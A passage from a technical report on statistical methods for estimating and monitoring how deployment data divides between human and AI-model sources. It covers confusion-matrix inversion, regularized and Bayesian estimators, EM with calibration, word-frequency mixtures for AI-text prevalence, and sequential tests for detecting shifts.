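Lipton and colleagues write that the soft matrix has an inverse whenever each source receives a higher average probability on its own responses than on any other source's. This condition guarantees an inverse for two or three sources, but not for four. Suppose four sources form two pairs, and the classifier gives each source's responses an average probability of 1/3 for the true source, 1/6 for its partner and 1/4 for each of the other two. A deployment split evenly between the two sources in the first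 pair yields an average probability of 1/4 for every source, and so does one split evenly between the two in the second pair, so the developer can't distinguish these deployments from the averages. The developer can detect this problem by computing σ, which is zero here.

### Merging sources that the classifier cannot separate

When the matrix has no inverse, Lipton and colleagues suggest merging the sources that the classifier confuses. The developer can then no longer estimate the merged sources' individual shares, but can still estimate the shares of the others. Lipton and colleagues also mention the pseudo-inverse, a substitute that exists for every matrix. When several sets of weights fit the counts equally well, the pseudo-inverse returns the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. The data provide no reason to prefer that set, so the result can look precise even when the counts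 can't distinguish two sources.

A nearly singular confusion matrix is harder to notice than a singular one because it still has an inverse, so BBSE returns an answer. In Ziegler and Czyż's three-class example, with 500 labelled and 500 unlabelled items and true unlabelled shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, BBSE returned negative shares because two of its estimates are very imprecise. Even with an exactly known matrix, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points for the first share but about 72 for each of the other two. The sum of those two shares is as precise as the first share, since all three add up to 1. A developer in this position can report that sum without estimating how it divides between the two classes.

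As with successive model versions, merging classes biases the estimate if the mixture inside the merged class changes. In the three-source example, suppose the developer combines models A and B into one class called "model". In the training data, the classifier mistakes 3.2% of this class for human writing. In deployment the rate is 2.75%, because model B, which it mistakes for human writing less often, now makes up more of the class. The training rate gives an estimated human share of (20.2 − 3.2) / (90 − 3.2) = 19.6%, when the true share is 20%. The bias is small because the classifier rarely mistakes either model's responses for human writing. It would be serious if the classifier made this mistake much more often for one model than for the other.

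### Regularized estimation

Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, address the problem that a matrix measured on a small sample may be close to having no inverse, which makes the estimated weights arbitrarily bad. Their method, RLLS, starts from the assumption that nothing has changed, so that every weight equals 1, and estimates the departure θ = w − 1. It chooses θ to minimize

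‖Jθ − d‖ + Δ‖θ‖

where d is the difference between the counted shares in deployment and the counted shares that the classifier would produce on the training mixture. The first term is small when θ explains this difference. The second is a penalty on large shifts, and Δ is an upper limit on the likely error in the measured matrix, so the penalty is heavier when the labelled sample is small. The final weights are 1 + λθ, where λ lies between 0 and 1 and pulls the estimate further towards no change.

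The resulting bound holds without the minimum number of labelled examples that BBSE's bound requires. It also depends on the size of the shift, ‖θ‖, instead of ‖w‖, so one of its terms vanishes if the mixture hasn't changed. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues calculate that it improves on BBSE's bound by a factor of k.

The experimental evidence is less clear. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues tested both methods on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). With large shifts and large deployment samples, they report weight errors ten times smaller than those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues later compared RLLS and BBSE on the same datasets and found that they performed about equally well. The benefit of regularization seems to depend on test conditions, so a developer shouldn't count on a tenfold reduction in error.

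How much to shrink the estimate also depends on its purpose. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues want weights for retraining a classifier, and choose λ to limit that classifier's expected error. Retraining with noisy weights can be worse than retraining with none, so shrinking them towards 1 is sensible. Lipton and colleagues similarly leave all weights at 1 if σ falls below a chosen threshold. But heavy shrinkage would mislead someone who wants to know the mixture. With λ = 0.5, perfect estimates in the three-source example would become 0.7, 1 and 1.75, and model B's estimated share would be 35% instead of the true 50%.

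### Negative estimates

The corrected shares always add up to 1 because every column of M does, but an individual share can fall below 0 or rise above 1. This happens most often with rare sources. Suppose a source's true share is 2% and the classifier is right 77% of the time on both this source and the only other source. With 1,000 responses, the corrected share has a standard error of 2.5 points, so it is negative about one time in five.

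In training, a negative weight would reward the model for getting an example wrong, so Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) lists other remedies, such as setting negative shares to zero and rescaling the rest, or choosing the valid shares that best match the counts. The second option is usually better for three or more sources, because it adjusts the other shares to fit the counts instead of scaling them all by the same factor.

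Every such remedy biases the estimates for sources near zero upward, because it removes negative errors and keeps positive ones. In the 77% example, a source that had disappeared would still receive an average share of about 1%. A developer who averages many daily estimates should average the uncorrected values first and then correct any negative averages.

A strongly negative estimate can also be a warning. The 77% classifier would assign 23% of the responses to a source even if that source were absent, so a count of 15% is too low for any mixture of the two sources. With 1,000 responses, the gap is far too large to be sampling error. Either the classifier's error rates must have changed or a new source must have appeared, and replacing the estimate with zero would hide this.

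### Carrying uncertainty through the inversion

The standard errors so far do not include uncertainty in the confusion matrix. If the developer measured the matrix on 1,000 held-out responses per source, the standard error for the 63.1% classifier rises from 6.0 to about 7.3 points. Even with unlimited deployment responses, an error of about 4.1 points would remain, which only more labelled responses could reduce. For the 99.3% classifier, uncertainty in the matrix adds almost nothing to the standard error.

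The bootstrap is a simple way to include both kinds of error. The developer resamples the labelled and deployment samples with replacement, redoes the inversion, and repeats both steps hundreds of times. The spread of the results gives an approximate interval for each share.

Si, Park and colleagues (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, developed intervals that contain all the true weights with a chosen probability, whatever the sample size. They put a confidence interval around every entry of the confusion matrix and every counted share, which makes 12 intervals for three sources. They then solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, and carry the lower and upper limits through every step. The final intervals are often very wide, because each step assumes the worst case, even when the worst cases at different steps can't occur together.

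Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, replace the elimination steps with linear programming. They find the smallest and largest value each weight can take when all the weights are non-negative and consistent with all the entry-by-entry intervals. They prove that the resulting intervals keep the same guarantee as those of Si and colleagues and are never wider. On synthetic data with 200 or more classes, the older intervals were typically about 1,900 times as wide.

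The guaranteed interval is still wide when sources are hard to separate. With the 63.1% classifier, 1,000 labelled responses from each source and 1,000 deployment responses split evenly between the two, Li and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval for each share that runs from below 20% to above 80%. The standard error of 7.3 points gives an approximate interval of 36% to 64%. The approximate interval is probably more useful for routine monitoring, and the guaranteed one is better suited to decisions where missing a shift would have serious consequences.

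Ziegler and Czyż offer a Bayesian alternative that does not invert the matrix. They place a prior distribution over the shares and the error rates, then update it with the labelled and unlabelled counts. This gives a probability distribution over possible mixtures, none of which has a negative share. In their example with three classes, two of them nearly indistinguishable, the distribution was narrow for the first class's share and for the combined share of the other two, but wide for the split between those two. A developer can therefore see which parts of the estimate the data support.

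*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) extends this approach for two classes by sorting the classifier's scores into several bins instead of using only its yes-or-no answers. On simulated and real datasets, the method's intervals became narrower than those of existing methods as the classifier improved and as the labelled sample grew relative to the unlabelled one. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) proposes a method for many classes that shares information about error rates between similar classes. This could suit successive versions of one model, for which labelled responses may be scarce, but only if the classifier makes similar mistakes on them.

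Ignoring uncertainty in the estimated weights can invalidate later calculations. Li and colleagues used estimated weights to build prediction sets, lists of possible labels designed to contain the true one 90% of the time. Sets based on a single estimate of the weights contained the true label less than 90% of the time when there were only 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled examples, and also with larger samples when the shift was extreme. Sets that allowed for the whole range of plausible weights stayed above 90%.

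Li and colleagues also ran a test with driving images from Singapore as the labelled data and images from Boston as the new data, where the classes had probably changed in appearance as well as frequency. Even the true weights gave coverage below 90%. The sets built from ranges of weights stayed above 90%, but only because the intervals were wide enough to absorb some of the error from the failed assumption. That protection shrinks as the samples grow, because the intervals narrow while the error remains.

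## Estimating source proportions by maximum likelihood

Maximum-likelihood estimation uses the classifier's probabilities for each response to find the source proportions that make the deployment responses as a whole most probable. Confusion-matrix inversion, in its basic form, uses only the predicted source, so a response with a 99% chance of coming from model B counts the same as one with a 51% chance. Maximum likelihood is usually more accurate than inversion, but it can be much worse if the probabilities are wrong.

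### The EM procedure

The standard procedure comes from *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002). It applies the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, a general method for problems with missing data. Here the missing data are the sources of the deployment responses.

The procedure starts from the training shares, as if nothing had changed. It multiplies each response's source probabilities by the ratio of the current estimated share to the training share, and rescales them to add up to 1. The average of these new probabilities over all responses becomes the next estimate of the shares, and the procedure repeats until the estimate stops changing. In symbols:

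q₀(s) = p(s)

qₜ(s | xₖ) = [qₜ(s) / p(s)] p(s | xₖ) / Σⱼ [qₜ(j) / p(j)] p(j | xₖ)

qₜ₊₁(s) = (1/m) Σₖ qₜ(s | xₖ)

Here t counts the rounds, m is the number of deployment responses, and p(s | xₖ) is the classifier's probability that response k came from source s. The training share p(s) is the proportion of the classifier's labelled training data that came from source s, which may differ from the proportion in the reward model's training data.

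Suppose there are two sources with equal training shares, and the classifier gives four responses probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 of coming from source A. In the first round the ratios are all 1, so the new estimate for A is the plain average, 2.5 / 4 = 0.625. In the second round, the ratio is 0.625 / 0.5 = 1.25 for A and 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75 for B. The first response's probability becomes

(1.25 × 0.9) / (1.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.938.

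The other three become 0.870, 0.714 and 0.294, and the average rises to about 0.704. Further rounds raise the average to about 0.874, where it settles. Four responses are far too few for a real estimate and only illustrate the arithmetic.

To see why this maximizes the likelihood, recall that under the invariance assumption the probability of a deployment response x is Σₛ q(s) p(x | s). The developer doesn't know p(x | s), but Bayes' rule gives it as p(s | x) p(x) / p(s). Since p(x) doesn't depend on the unknown shares, the logarithm of the likelihood is a constant plus

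Σₖ log Σₛ [q(s) / p(s)] p(s | xₖ).

Each round of EM increases this sum or leaves it unchanged. Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure could get stuck at a local maximum. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proved that the sum is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

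The procedure also updates the source probabilities of individual responses. In the earlier example of outdated odds, reweighting with the new shares changes the odds from five to one for a human to five to four for model B. However, reweighting can make rare sources harder to detect. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) found in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that, under extreme shifts, reweighting slightly raised overall accuracy but made the classifier miss many more examples of rare classes.

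Saerens and colleagues compared EM with inversion on artificial data in which two classes were equally common in training. When the true share of one class in the new data was 10%, EM's average estimate was 14.7% and inversion's was 18.1%. At a true share of 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. On three medical datasets with a true share of 20%, EM was closer on two and inversion on the third. The comparison may be unfair to inversion because Saerens and colleagues measured the confusion matrix on the classifier's own training examples, which makes the correction too small.

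EM can also work after a change that makes inversion fail. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) proves that, for two classes and with unlimited data, EM still finds the true shares if the examples within each class change but the ratio p(x | A) / p(x | B) stays the same for every x. This could happen if users began sending harder prompts to both sources alike. The classifier's error rates would rise and the old confusion matrix would be wrong, but a given answer to a given prompt might still be twice as probable from A as from B. For EM to work, the classifier's probabilities would have to be right for each kind of prompt, not just on average over the old prompts. If only source B received the harder prompts, the ratios would change and EM would fail too.

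### Why calibration matters

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives each of 100 responses an 80% chance of coming from A, about 80 of them should come from A. EM needs a calibrated classifier because it uses these probabilities without correcting them, while inversion avoids this requirement by measuring the classifier's mistakes separately.

Suppose a classifier names the right source for 80% of the responses from each of two sources, which had equal shares in the labelled data. If A's true deployment share is 70%, the classifier names A for 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62% of the responses. EM's estimate then depends on how confident the classifier is in its answers:

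| Confidence in every answer | EM's estimate of A's share |
|---|---|
| 70% | 80% |
| 80% (calibrated) | 70% |
| 95% | 63.3% |
| 100% | 62% |

EM corrects for mistakes only to the extent that the classifier's probabilities reflect them. If the classifier always gives one source a probability of 1, EM returns the raw count of its predictions, and more deployment responses would not help. Garg and colleagues derive a formula for the error in this case. The error is proportional both to the size of the shift and to the gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy.

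*A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) argues that when the classifier estimates the probabilities poorly, EM does not even approximate maximum likelihood. This is a practical problem because modern neural networks are often overconfident.

### Bias-corrected calibration

A developer can calibrate a finished classifier using held-out labelled responses. The most common method, temperature scaling, starts from the raw scores zᵢ that the classifier computes for each source i before turning them into probabilities. It divides them all by one number T:

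pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The developer chooses the T that makes the held-out labels most probable. A T above 1 makes the classifier less confident. But a single number can't correct a classifier that systematically favours one source, so Alexandari and colleagues add a constant for each source, making the score zᵢ / T + bᵢ. They call this bias-corrected temperature scaling. Vector scaling, an older method, also adds these constants but replaces 1/T with a separate multiplier for each source.

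They tested these methods on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, by drawing new class shares from a Dirichlet distribution. A few classes dominate when the distribution's parameter is 0.1, and the shares are nearly equal when it is 10. The table shows the median squared error in the importance weights, in thousandths, for the most extreme shifts, with 8,000 labelled and 8,000 unlabelled images. The BBSE results are for the soft version.

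| Calibration | EM | BBSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 0.92 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.91 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.22 | 1.04 |
| Vector scaling | 0.20 | 1.03 |

Without calibration, EM's error was almost nine times BBSE's, but with bias correction it was about a fifth of BBSE's. EM's advantage depends on the size of the shift. With mild shifts and the same sample sizes, the errors after bias-corrected temperature scaling were 0.47 for EM and 0.48 for BBSE. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the regularized method RLLS did slightly better than EM when the shifts were mild and the samples large.

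Expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, does not predict these differences. It compares confidence with accuracy only for the class the classifier ranks highest. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.00% after ordinary temperature scaling and 0.92% after bias correction, but EM's error was about 30 times as large after ordinary temperature scaling. Alexandari and colleagues found that the probability a classifier assigns to the true labels of held-out data is a better predictor.

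Systematic bias can make EM estimate a shift when the mixture hasn't changed. If model B supplied 20% of the labelled responses but the classifier gives it an average probability of 25%, the first round of EM moves its estimated share from 20% to 25%. Alexandari and colleagues suggest replacing the training shares in the formula with the classifier's average probabilities on held-out data, and prove that EM then detects no shift when there is none. On a dataset of eye scans with ordinary temperature scaling, using the true training shares made the reweighted classifier's accuracy fall by about 65 percentage points in one test and 92 in another. With the average probabilities, accuracy rose by about two points in both.

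Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Label counts gave smaller errors in the weights when the calibration had no bias correction. Bias-corrected calibration largely removes the need to choose, because fitting the constants bᵢ makes the average probabilities equal the label frequencies on the held-out data.

### How EM and inversion are related

Garg and colleagues show that both methods solve the same problem with different summaries of each response. Let z be any summary computed from x, such as the predicted source or the full list of probabilities. Under label shift, p(z | s) stays the same, so

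q(z) = Σₛ p(z | s) q(s) for every value of z.

If z is the classifier's predicted source, there is one equation per source, and solving them is confusion-matrix inversion. If z is the classifier's full list of source probabilities, it has too many possible values to solve the equations one by one, so maximum likelihood finds the source shares that bring the predicted distribution of z closest to the observed one. When the classifier is calibrated, p(s | z) is the probability it gives to source s, so the EM formula can use that probability directly.

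EM's estimate provably converges to the true source proportions if the classifier is calibrated and its soft confusion matrix is invertible. Calibration alone is not enough, because a classifier that ignored the text and always output the training proportions would be perfectly calibrated but give no information about the deployment proportions.

The source probabilities must also be calibrated jointly, not just one at a time. Garg and colleagues construct a three-class example in which each class's probability is calibrated on its own, but some of the full lists of probabilities are wrong. With true shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, EM gives about 83.5%, 8.0% and 8.4%, even with unlimited data.

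Garg and colleagues also explain why EM usually outperforms BBSE. A confusion matrix can provide a crude calibration. For each predicted source, the developer uses the frequencies of the true sources in the labelled data as the probabilities. These probabilities are calibrated, but they are the same for every response with the same predicted source, however confident the classifier was. When Garg and colleagues ran maximum likelihood on them, it performed about as well as BBSE. They conclude that EM's advantage comes from using finer-grained probabilities, not from maximizing a likelihood.

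An invented example shows how much those probabilities can add. Suppose a calibrated classifier is 99% sure of its answer on half of the labelled responses and 55% sure on the other half, with two equally common sources. Its overall accuracy is 77%. With 1,000 deployment responses and no error in the calibration or the matrix, the standard errors are:

| True share of source A | Inversion with predicted sources | Inversion with average probabilities | EM |
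|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 points | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 95% | 2.6 points | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |

Averaging the probabilities is as good as EM when the mixture hasn't changed. When the shift is large, a response that almost certainly came from the rare source is very informative, and EM gives it more weight. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where EM's advantage over soft BBSE disappeared for mild shifts.

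Garg and colleagues' error bound has one term that shrinks as the number of deployment responses grows and another that depends on the calibration error. Only better calibration reduces the second term. More labelled data helps improve calibration, but some error will always remain if the calibration method can't represent the needed correction.

### Updating the estimate one response at a time

Zhang and colleagues propose LEIP, which counts predicted labels instead of averaging probabilities. Its first estimate of the shares comes from the predicted sources of the responses on which the classifier is most confident. The fraction of responses it includes is the classifier's lowest recognition rate for any source in the labelled data. If the classifier recognizes 85% of the responses from that source, LEIP starts with the 85% of deployment responses on which the classifier is most confident.

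LEIP then goes through the remaining responses in order of decreasing confidence. For each, it reweights the probabilities using the current shares, as in EM, adds the most probable source to the count and updates the shares. Finally, it reweights all the responses with the resulting shares and counts the most probable sources again. Because LEIP uses only the top-ranked source, the probabilities can be somewhat wrong as long as the ranking after reweighting is right.

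Zhang and colleagues tested LEIP on CIFAR-10 and MNIST with 50 random shifts for each setting. These are the mean squared errors in the weights, in thousandths, on CIFAR-10 with extreme shifts and 2,500 labelled images for calibration:

| Calibration | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
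| Vector scaling | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Classify and count had an error of 50.1. LEIP's advantage over EM was larger for mild shifts, where LEIP had an error of 0.33 after bias-corrected temperature scaling, compared with 1.15 for EM. But EM did slightly better on MNIST with ordinary temperature scaling.

LEIP assumes that the classifier is accurate and highly confident about most examples, which is true for these datasets but not for closely related models. The calibrated classifier that is right 80% of the time is equally confident in every answer. When the true share is 70%, reweighting never changes which source it ranks first for a response, so LEIP returns the raw count of 62%, while EM returns 70%. LEIP would therefore be a poor choice for estimating how traffic divides between two similar versions of a model.

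### Fitting a mixture to word frequencies

A developer can also apply maximum likelihood without a classifier by modelling p(x | s) directly. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, did this to estimate how much of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences came from language models. They treat each sentence as a draw from the mixture (1 − a) P + a Q, where P describes human sentences, Q describes AI sentences and a is the AI share. The estimate is the value of a that maximizes

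Σₖ log [ (1 − a) P(xₖ) + a Q(xₖ) ].

To estimate P, they took reviews from before ChatGPT and measured each adjective's frequency, meaning the fraction of sentences that contain it. They treated adjectives as occurring independently, so the probability of a sentence is the product of the frequencies of the adjectives it contains, times one minus the frequency of each adjective it doesn't contain. They estimated Q the same way, using reviews that a language model wrote from the same papers and review instructions.

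The method can work even when most sentences are impossible to attribute. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 0.1% of human sentences and 2% of AI sentences. If it appears in 0.29% of sentences in a new corpus, the AI share is (0.29 − 0.1) / (2 − 0.1) = 10%, although more than 99% of its sentences don't contain the word. The full method combines evidence from all the adjectives.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on artificial mixtures with known AI shares, using reviews from the 2018 to 2022 ICLR conferences as the human reference texts. Its error was below 1.8 percentage points on reviews from ICLR 2023 and from NeurIPS, another conference, and below 2.4 points on reviews from CoRL, a robotics conference. The best of three classifier-based methods had errors of up to 6.2 points on ICLR and 11.2 points on the other conferences. Liang and colleagues describe the classifier approach as labelling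 documents and counting them, so this comparison doesn't show that their method would beat a corrected count or calibrated EM.

On real reviews, the estimated AI share for ICLR rose from 1.6% just before ChatGPT's release to 10.6% a year later. The true share before the release was probably close to zero, so the 1.6% estimate indicates the method's error. Light proofreading by ChatGPT barely changed the estimates, but the method detected reviews that ChatGPT had expanded from an outline.

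*AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (Liu, He et al., 2025) applied the method to about 2.06 million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024. The estimated share of AI-generated sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking ones. The study estimated a separate share for each paper's introduction and discussion, some with as few as 30 sentences. These shares can't be negative, so their average has the same upward bias near zero as clipped inversion estimates, which may account for part of the initial 3.8% and 5.7%.

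*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) also fitted a share to each document, and counted documents above 15% as AI-assisted. By this measure, 26.65% of the reviews and 3.31% of the papers at the most recent ICLR in its data were AI-assisted. These figures are shares of documents, so they are not comparable with Liang and colleagues' estimates of the share of sentences. The cutoff also turns the method into a classifier, so its counts would need the same correction for misclassification as any other classifier's.

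Sources other than "human" and "AI" would each need their own word frequencies or a better model of their text. ATLAS, the attribution method that trains a separate language model for each family, already computes the probability of a text under each model. A developer could use these probabilities in the same likelihood to estimate the shares of several families, although Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS only on attributing individual texts.

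### Choosing a method

EM with bias-corrected calibration is the best default for a developer with access to the classifier's probabilities and enough labelled responses from every source. EM should improve most on inversion when the mixture has changed a lot and the classifier is much surer of some responses than others. The evidence comes mainly from images, so it's worth testing EM on artificial mixtures of held-out responses with known shares, as Liang and colleagues did. Such a test can reveal poor calibration, but not whether the sources have changed in deployment.

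Inverting the confusion matrix is safer when the classifier returns only a label or its probabilities are badly calibrated. Even with badly calibrated probabilities, though, inversion can be less accurate than EM if the confusion matrix is estimated from few examples. On the five-class eye scans, Alexandari and colleagues used 500 labelled examples and reduced the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 50%. The median squared error in the weights was 0.35 for uncalibrated EM, compared with 0.92 for RLLS and 1.40 for BBSE, which are both inversion methods. When they instead raised the healthy share to 90%, RLLS did best.

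Fitting word frequencies suits very large collections of text, especially when the goal is only to estimate how much of the text came from AI. It needs about ten million times less computation per sentence than the classifier-based method Liang and colleagues compared it with. LEIP is worth trying when the sources are as easy to separate as different companies' chat models, but the evidence for it so far comes from two image datasets.

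Running both EM and inversion on the same responses takes little extra work and provides a check. If their estimates differ by more than sampling error can explain, either the calibration is poor or the sources' responses have changed. A strongly negative share from inversion is also a warning sign, but EM can't produce one because its shares always lie between 0 and 1.

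## Detecting a change in the mixture and following it over time

The estimators described so far give the current proportions of the sources, but their results vary from sample to sample even when the mixture stays the same. To find out whether the mixture has changed, a developer can use a statistical test, which shows whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting a model only after a test has found a likely shift, because an unnecessary correction can make the model worse.

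### Comparing the classifier's outputs

The test runs the same classifier on held-out training data and deployment data, and compares the two sets of predictions. It produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. The developer raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a chosen significance level, often 5%. This level is also the rate of false alarms.

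The test works because of the equation behind confusion-matrix inversion. Let M be the confusion matrix, and p and q the lists of training and deployment shares. Under the invariance assumption, the classifier's predicted shares are Mp in training and Mq in deployment, and they differ by

Mq − Mp = M(q − p).

Equal source shares therefore give equal predictions. If M is invertible, equal predictions also imply equal source shares, because M(q − p) is zero only when q = p.

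The held-out responses must have the same source proportions as the training data. If the developer held out equal numbers from each source but trained on unequal numbers, the test would detect that difference. A developer can also compare this week's deployment responses with last month's, which requires no new labels.

Lipton and colleagues tried the test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using 20,000 images to train the classifier, 20,000 held-out images and 20,000 new ones. They created a shift by deleting some of the fives from the first two sets. When they deleted none, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a 5% threshold would give 5% false alarms. When they deleted half, the test was more likely to detect the shift than one that compared the images directly, and nearly as likely as one that used the true labels. When they deleted 80%, the test was much less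 likely to detect the shift if the classifier had trained for one round instead of five.

### False alarms and missed shifts when invariance fails

Without invariance, an alarm still shows that the data changed, because a fixed classifier gives the same distribution of predictions on the same distribution of data. But the mixture may not have changed. Suppose a classifier assigns to model B 80% of model B's responses and 10% of everyone else's:

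| What happens | Model B's true share | Share of model B's responses recognized | Share of all responses assigned to model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 80% | 24% |
| More traffic goes to model B | 25% | 80% | 27.5% |
| An update makes model B easier to recognize | 20% | 97.5% | 27.5% |
| More traffic goes to model B, and an update makes it harder to recognize | 25% | 66% | 24% |

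The test would raise the same alarm for the second and third rows. In the last row, the mixture has changed but the test can't detect it, however many responses the developer collects. Ko and colleagues' results for later model versions show that an update can easily have an effect of this size.

### How many responses the test needs

Suppose model B's share rises from 20% to 25%, while the classifier still recognizes 80% of model B's responses and wrongly assigns 10% of all others to it. The share assigned to model B then rises from 24% to 27.5%. The developer compares equal numbers of responses from before and after the change, using a two-sided test with a 5% significance level, and wants 80% power. The number needed in each sample is

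n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 × 0.76 + 0.275 × 0.725) / (0.275 − 0.24)² ≈ 2,400.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. The same calculation for the classifiers in the earlier examples, each equally accurate on model B and on everything else, gives:

| Classifier | Assigned share, before and after | Responses in each sample | New responses needed if the old rate is known exactly |
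|---|---|---|---|
| 99.3% accurate | 20.4%, 25.4% | 1,100 | 550 |
| 80% and 10%, as above | 24.0%, 27.5% | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| 77% accurate | 33.8%, 36.5% | 4,900 | 2,400 |
| 63.1% accurate | 42.1%, 43.5% | 22,000 | 11,000 |

Detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many responses. These figures also assume that the responses are independent. If one model writes every response in a conversation, a thousand responses from a hundred conversations contain much less information than a thousand responses from separate conversations.

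Very large samples can trigger alarms for changes that are unlikely to matter. With a million responses in each sample, for example, the classifier in the formula would usually detect a change of a quarter of a percentage point. The developer should therefore estimate the size of a change before acting on an alarm.

### Choosing a window

Continuous monitoring requires choosing how many recent responses to use for each estimate. Lipton and colleagues note that a longer window reduces random error but gives a less up-to-date estimate. Suppose 1,000 responses arrive each day, two sources each produce about half of them, and the classifier is 77% accurate. One day's corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.9 points. If a source's share is rising by one point a day, a seven-day average reduces the standard error to 1.1 points but lags three points behind today's share. A three-day window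 gives the smallest combined error from noise and lag, typically about 2 points. If the share rises by only a tenth of a point a day, the best window is about 12 days.

### Why repeated tests need a different threshold

A developer who runs an ordinary 5% test on fresh data every day for 30 days has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm, since 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79. Dividing the significance level by 30 keeps that chance to at most 5% over the month, but the developer must fix the number of tests in advance.

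Sequential tests remove that restriction. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called testing by betting. An imaginary bettor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that something has changed, at odds that would be fair if nothing had. The developer raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20. If nothing has changed, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5% by Ville's inequality, however often the developer checks.

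In the 80% and 10% example, suppose the developer knows that the classifier used to assign exactly 24% of responses to model B. The bettor can multiply the stake by 0.275 / 0.24 = 1.146 for each response assigned to model B, and by 0.725 / 0.76 = 0.954 for each response that is not. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 0.24 × 1.146 + 0.76 × 0.954 = 1. If model B's share has risen to 25%, the stake reaches 20 after about 920 responses on average.

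If 1,000 responses arrive before the change, the stake typically shrinks to about 4% of its starting value, and the alarm then takes roughly twice as long to sound. A rise to only 22% would usually raise no alarm, because these multipliers suit a larger change. Richter and colleagues instead train a small neural network on past data to choose the bets. They also let the developer set a tolerance so that the test ignores small changes.

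In tests on toxicity scores, the method compared language models with copies fine-tuned to remove their safety training. For Llama 3 8B, it detected even the copies closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. A developer could monitor the mixture by replacing the toxicity score with a source classifier's output, but an alarm would show that the proportions had changed only if the invariance assumption held.

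### Estimating shares that keep changing

Online label-shift methods update their estimates with each new batch of unlabelled data and allow the class shares to change at every step. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) measures performance by dynamic regret, which is the method's total loss minus the total loss from making the best choice at every step. No method can guarantee low regret if the shares change sharply and unpredictably at every step, so the guarantees depend on how much the shares change.

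Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, treat the problem as online regression. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of the current shares, and the regression algorithm determines how to combine it with earlier estimates. They prove that the algorithm achieves optimal dynamic regret without requiring information about how fast the shares will change, so a developer would not have to guess the right window. In their experiments, classifiers adapted this way were often 1 to 3% more accurate than those using earlier approaches.

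Bayesian estimators report a range of plausible shares with each estimate. In *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, Moreo, González and del Coz (2026) model how the classifier's full list of probabilities is distributed for each class, then find which mixtures of these distributions fit the new data. They compared several methods on 42 datasets of text, images and tables by checking how often 95% intervals contained the true share of a class. Their method's intervals missed the 95% target by 7.9 percentage points on average, and by 3.3 points after an adjustment on held-out samples. Ziegler and Czyż's Bayesian version of inversion missed it by 4.4 points without adjustment, but its estimates were less accurate and its intervals wider.

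Bootstrap intervals around classify and count missed the target by 39.3 points. This is a reason not to bootstrap an uncorrected count, because resampling measures the random error but doesn't remove the bias. The result doesn't apply to bootstrapping a corrected estimate.

For continuous monitoring, a developer can start each day with the previous day's distribution over the shares, widened to allow for change. More widening gives less weight to old data, as a shorter window would.

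### Monitoring errors with a few labels

A change in the mixture matters mainly if it makes the reward model less accurate. With a few labelled comparisons, a developer can monitor accuracy directly and avoid the invariance assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small stream of true labels with a larger stream of labels from another model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

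error rate = judged errors on unlabelled data + (true errors − judged errors) on labelled data,

where each term is a rate. If the judging model finds errors in 20% of the unlabelled cases, and in 22% of the labelled cases where the true rate is 26%, the estimate is 20 + (26 − 22) = 24%. The labelled cases correct the judge's bias, so the judge doesn't have to be accurate, though a better one makes the estimate less noisy.

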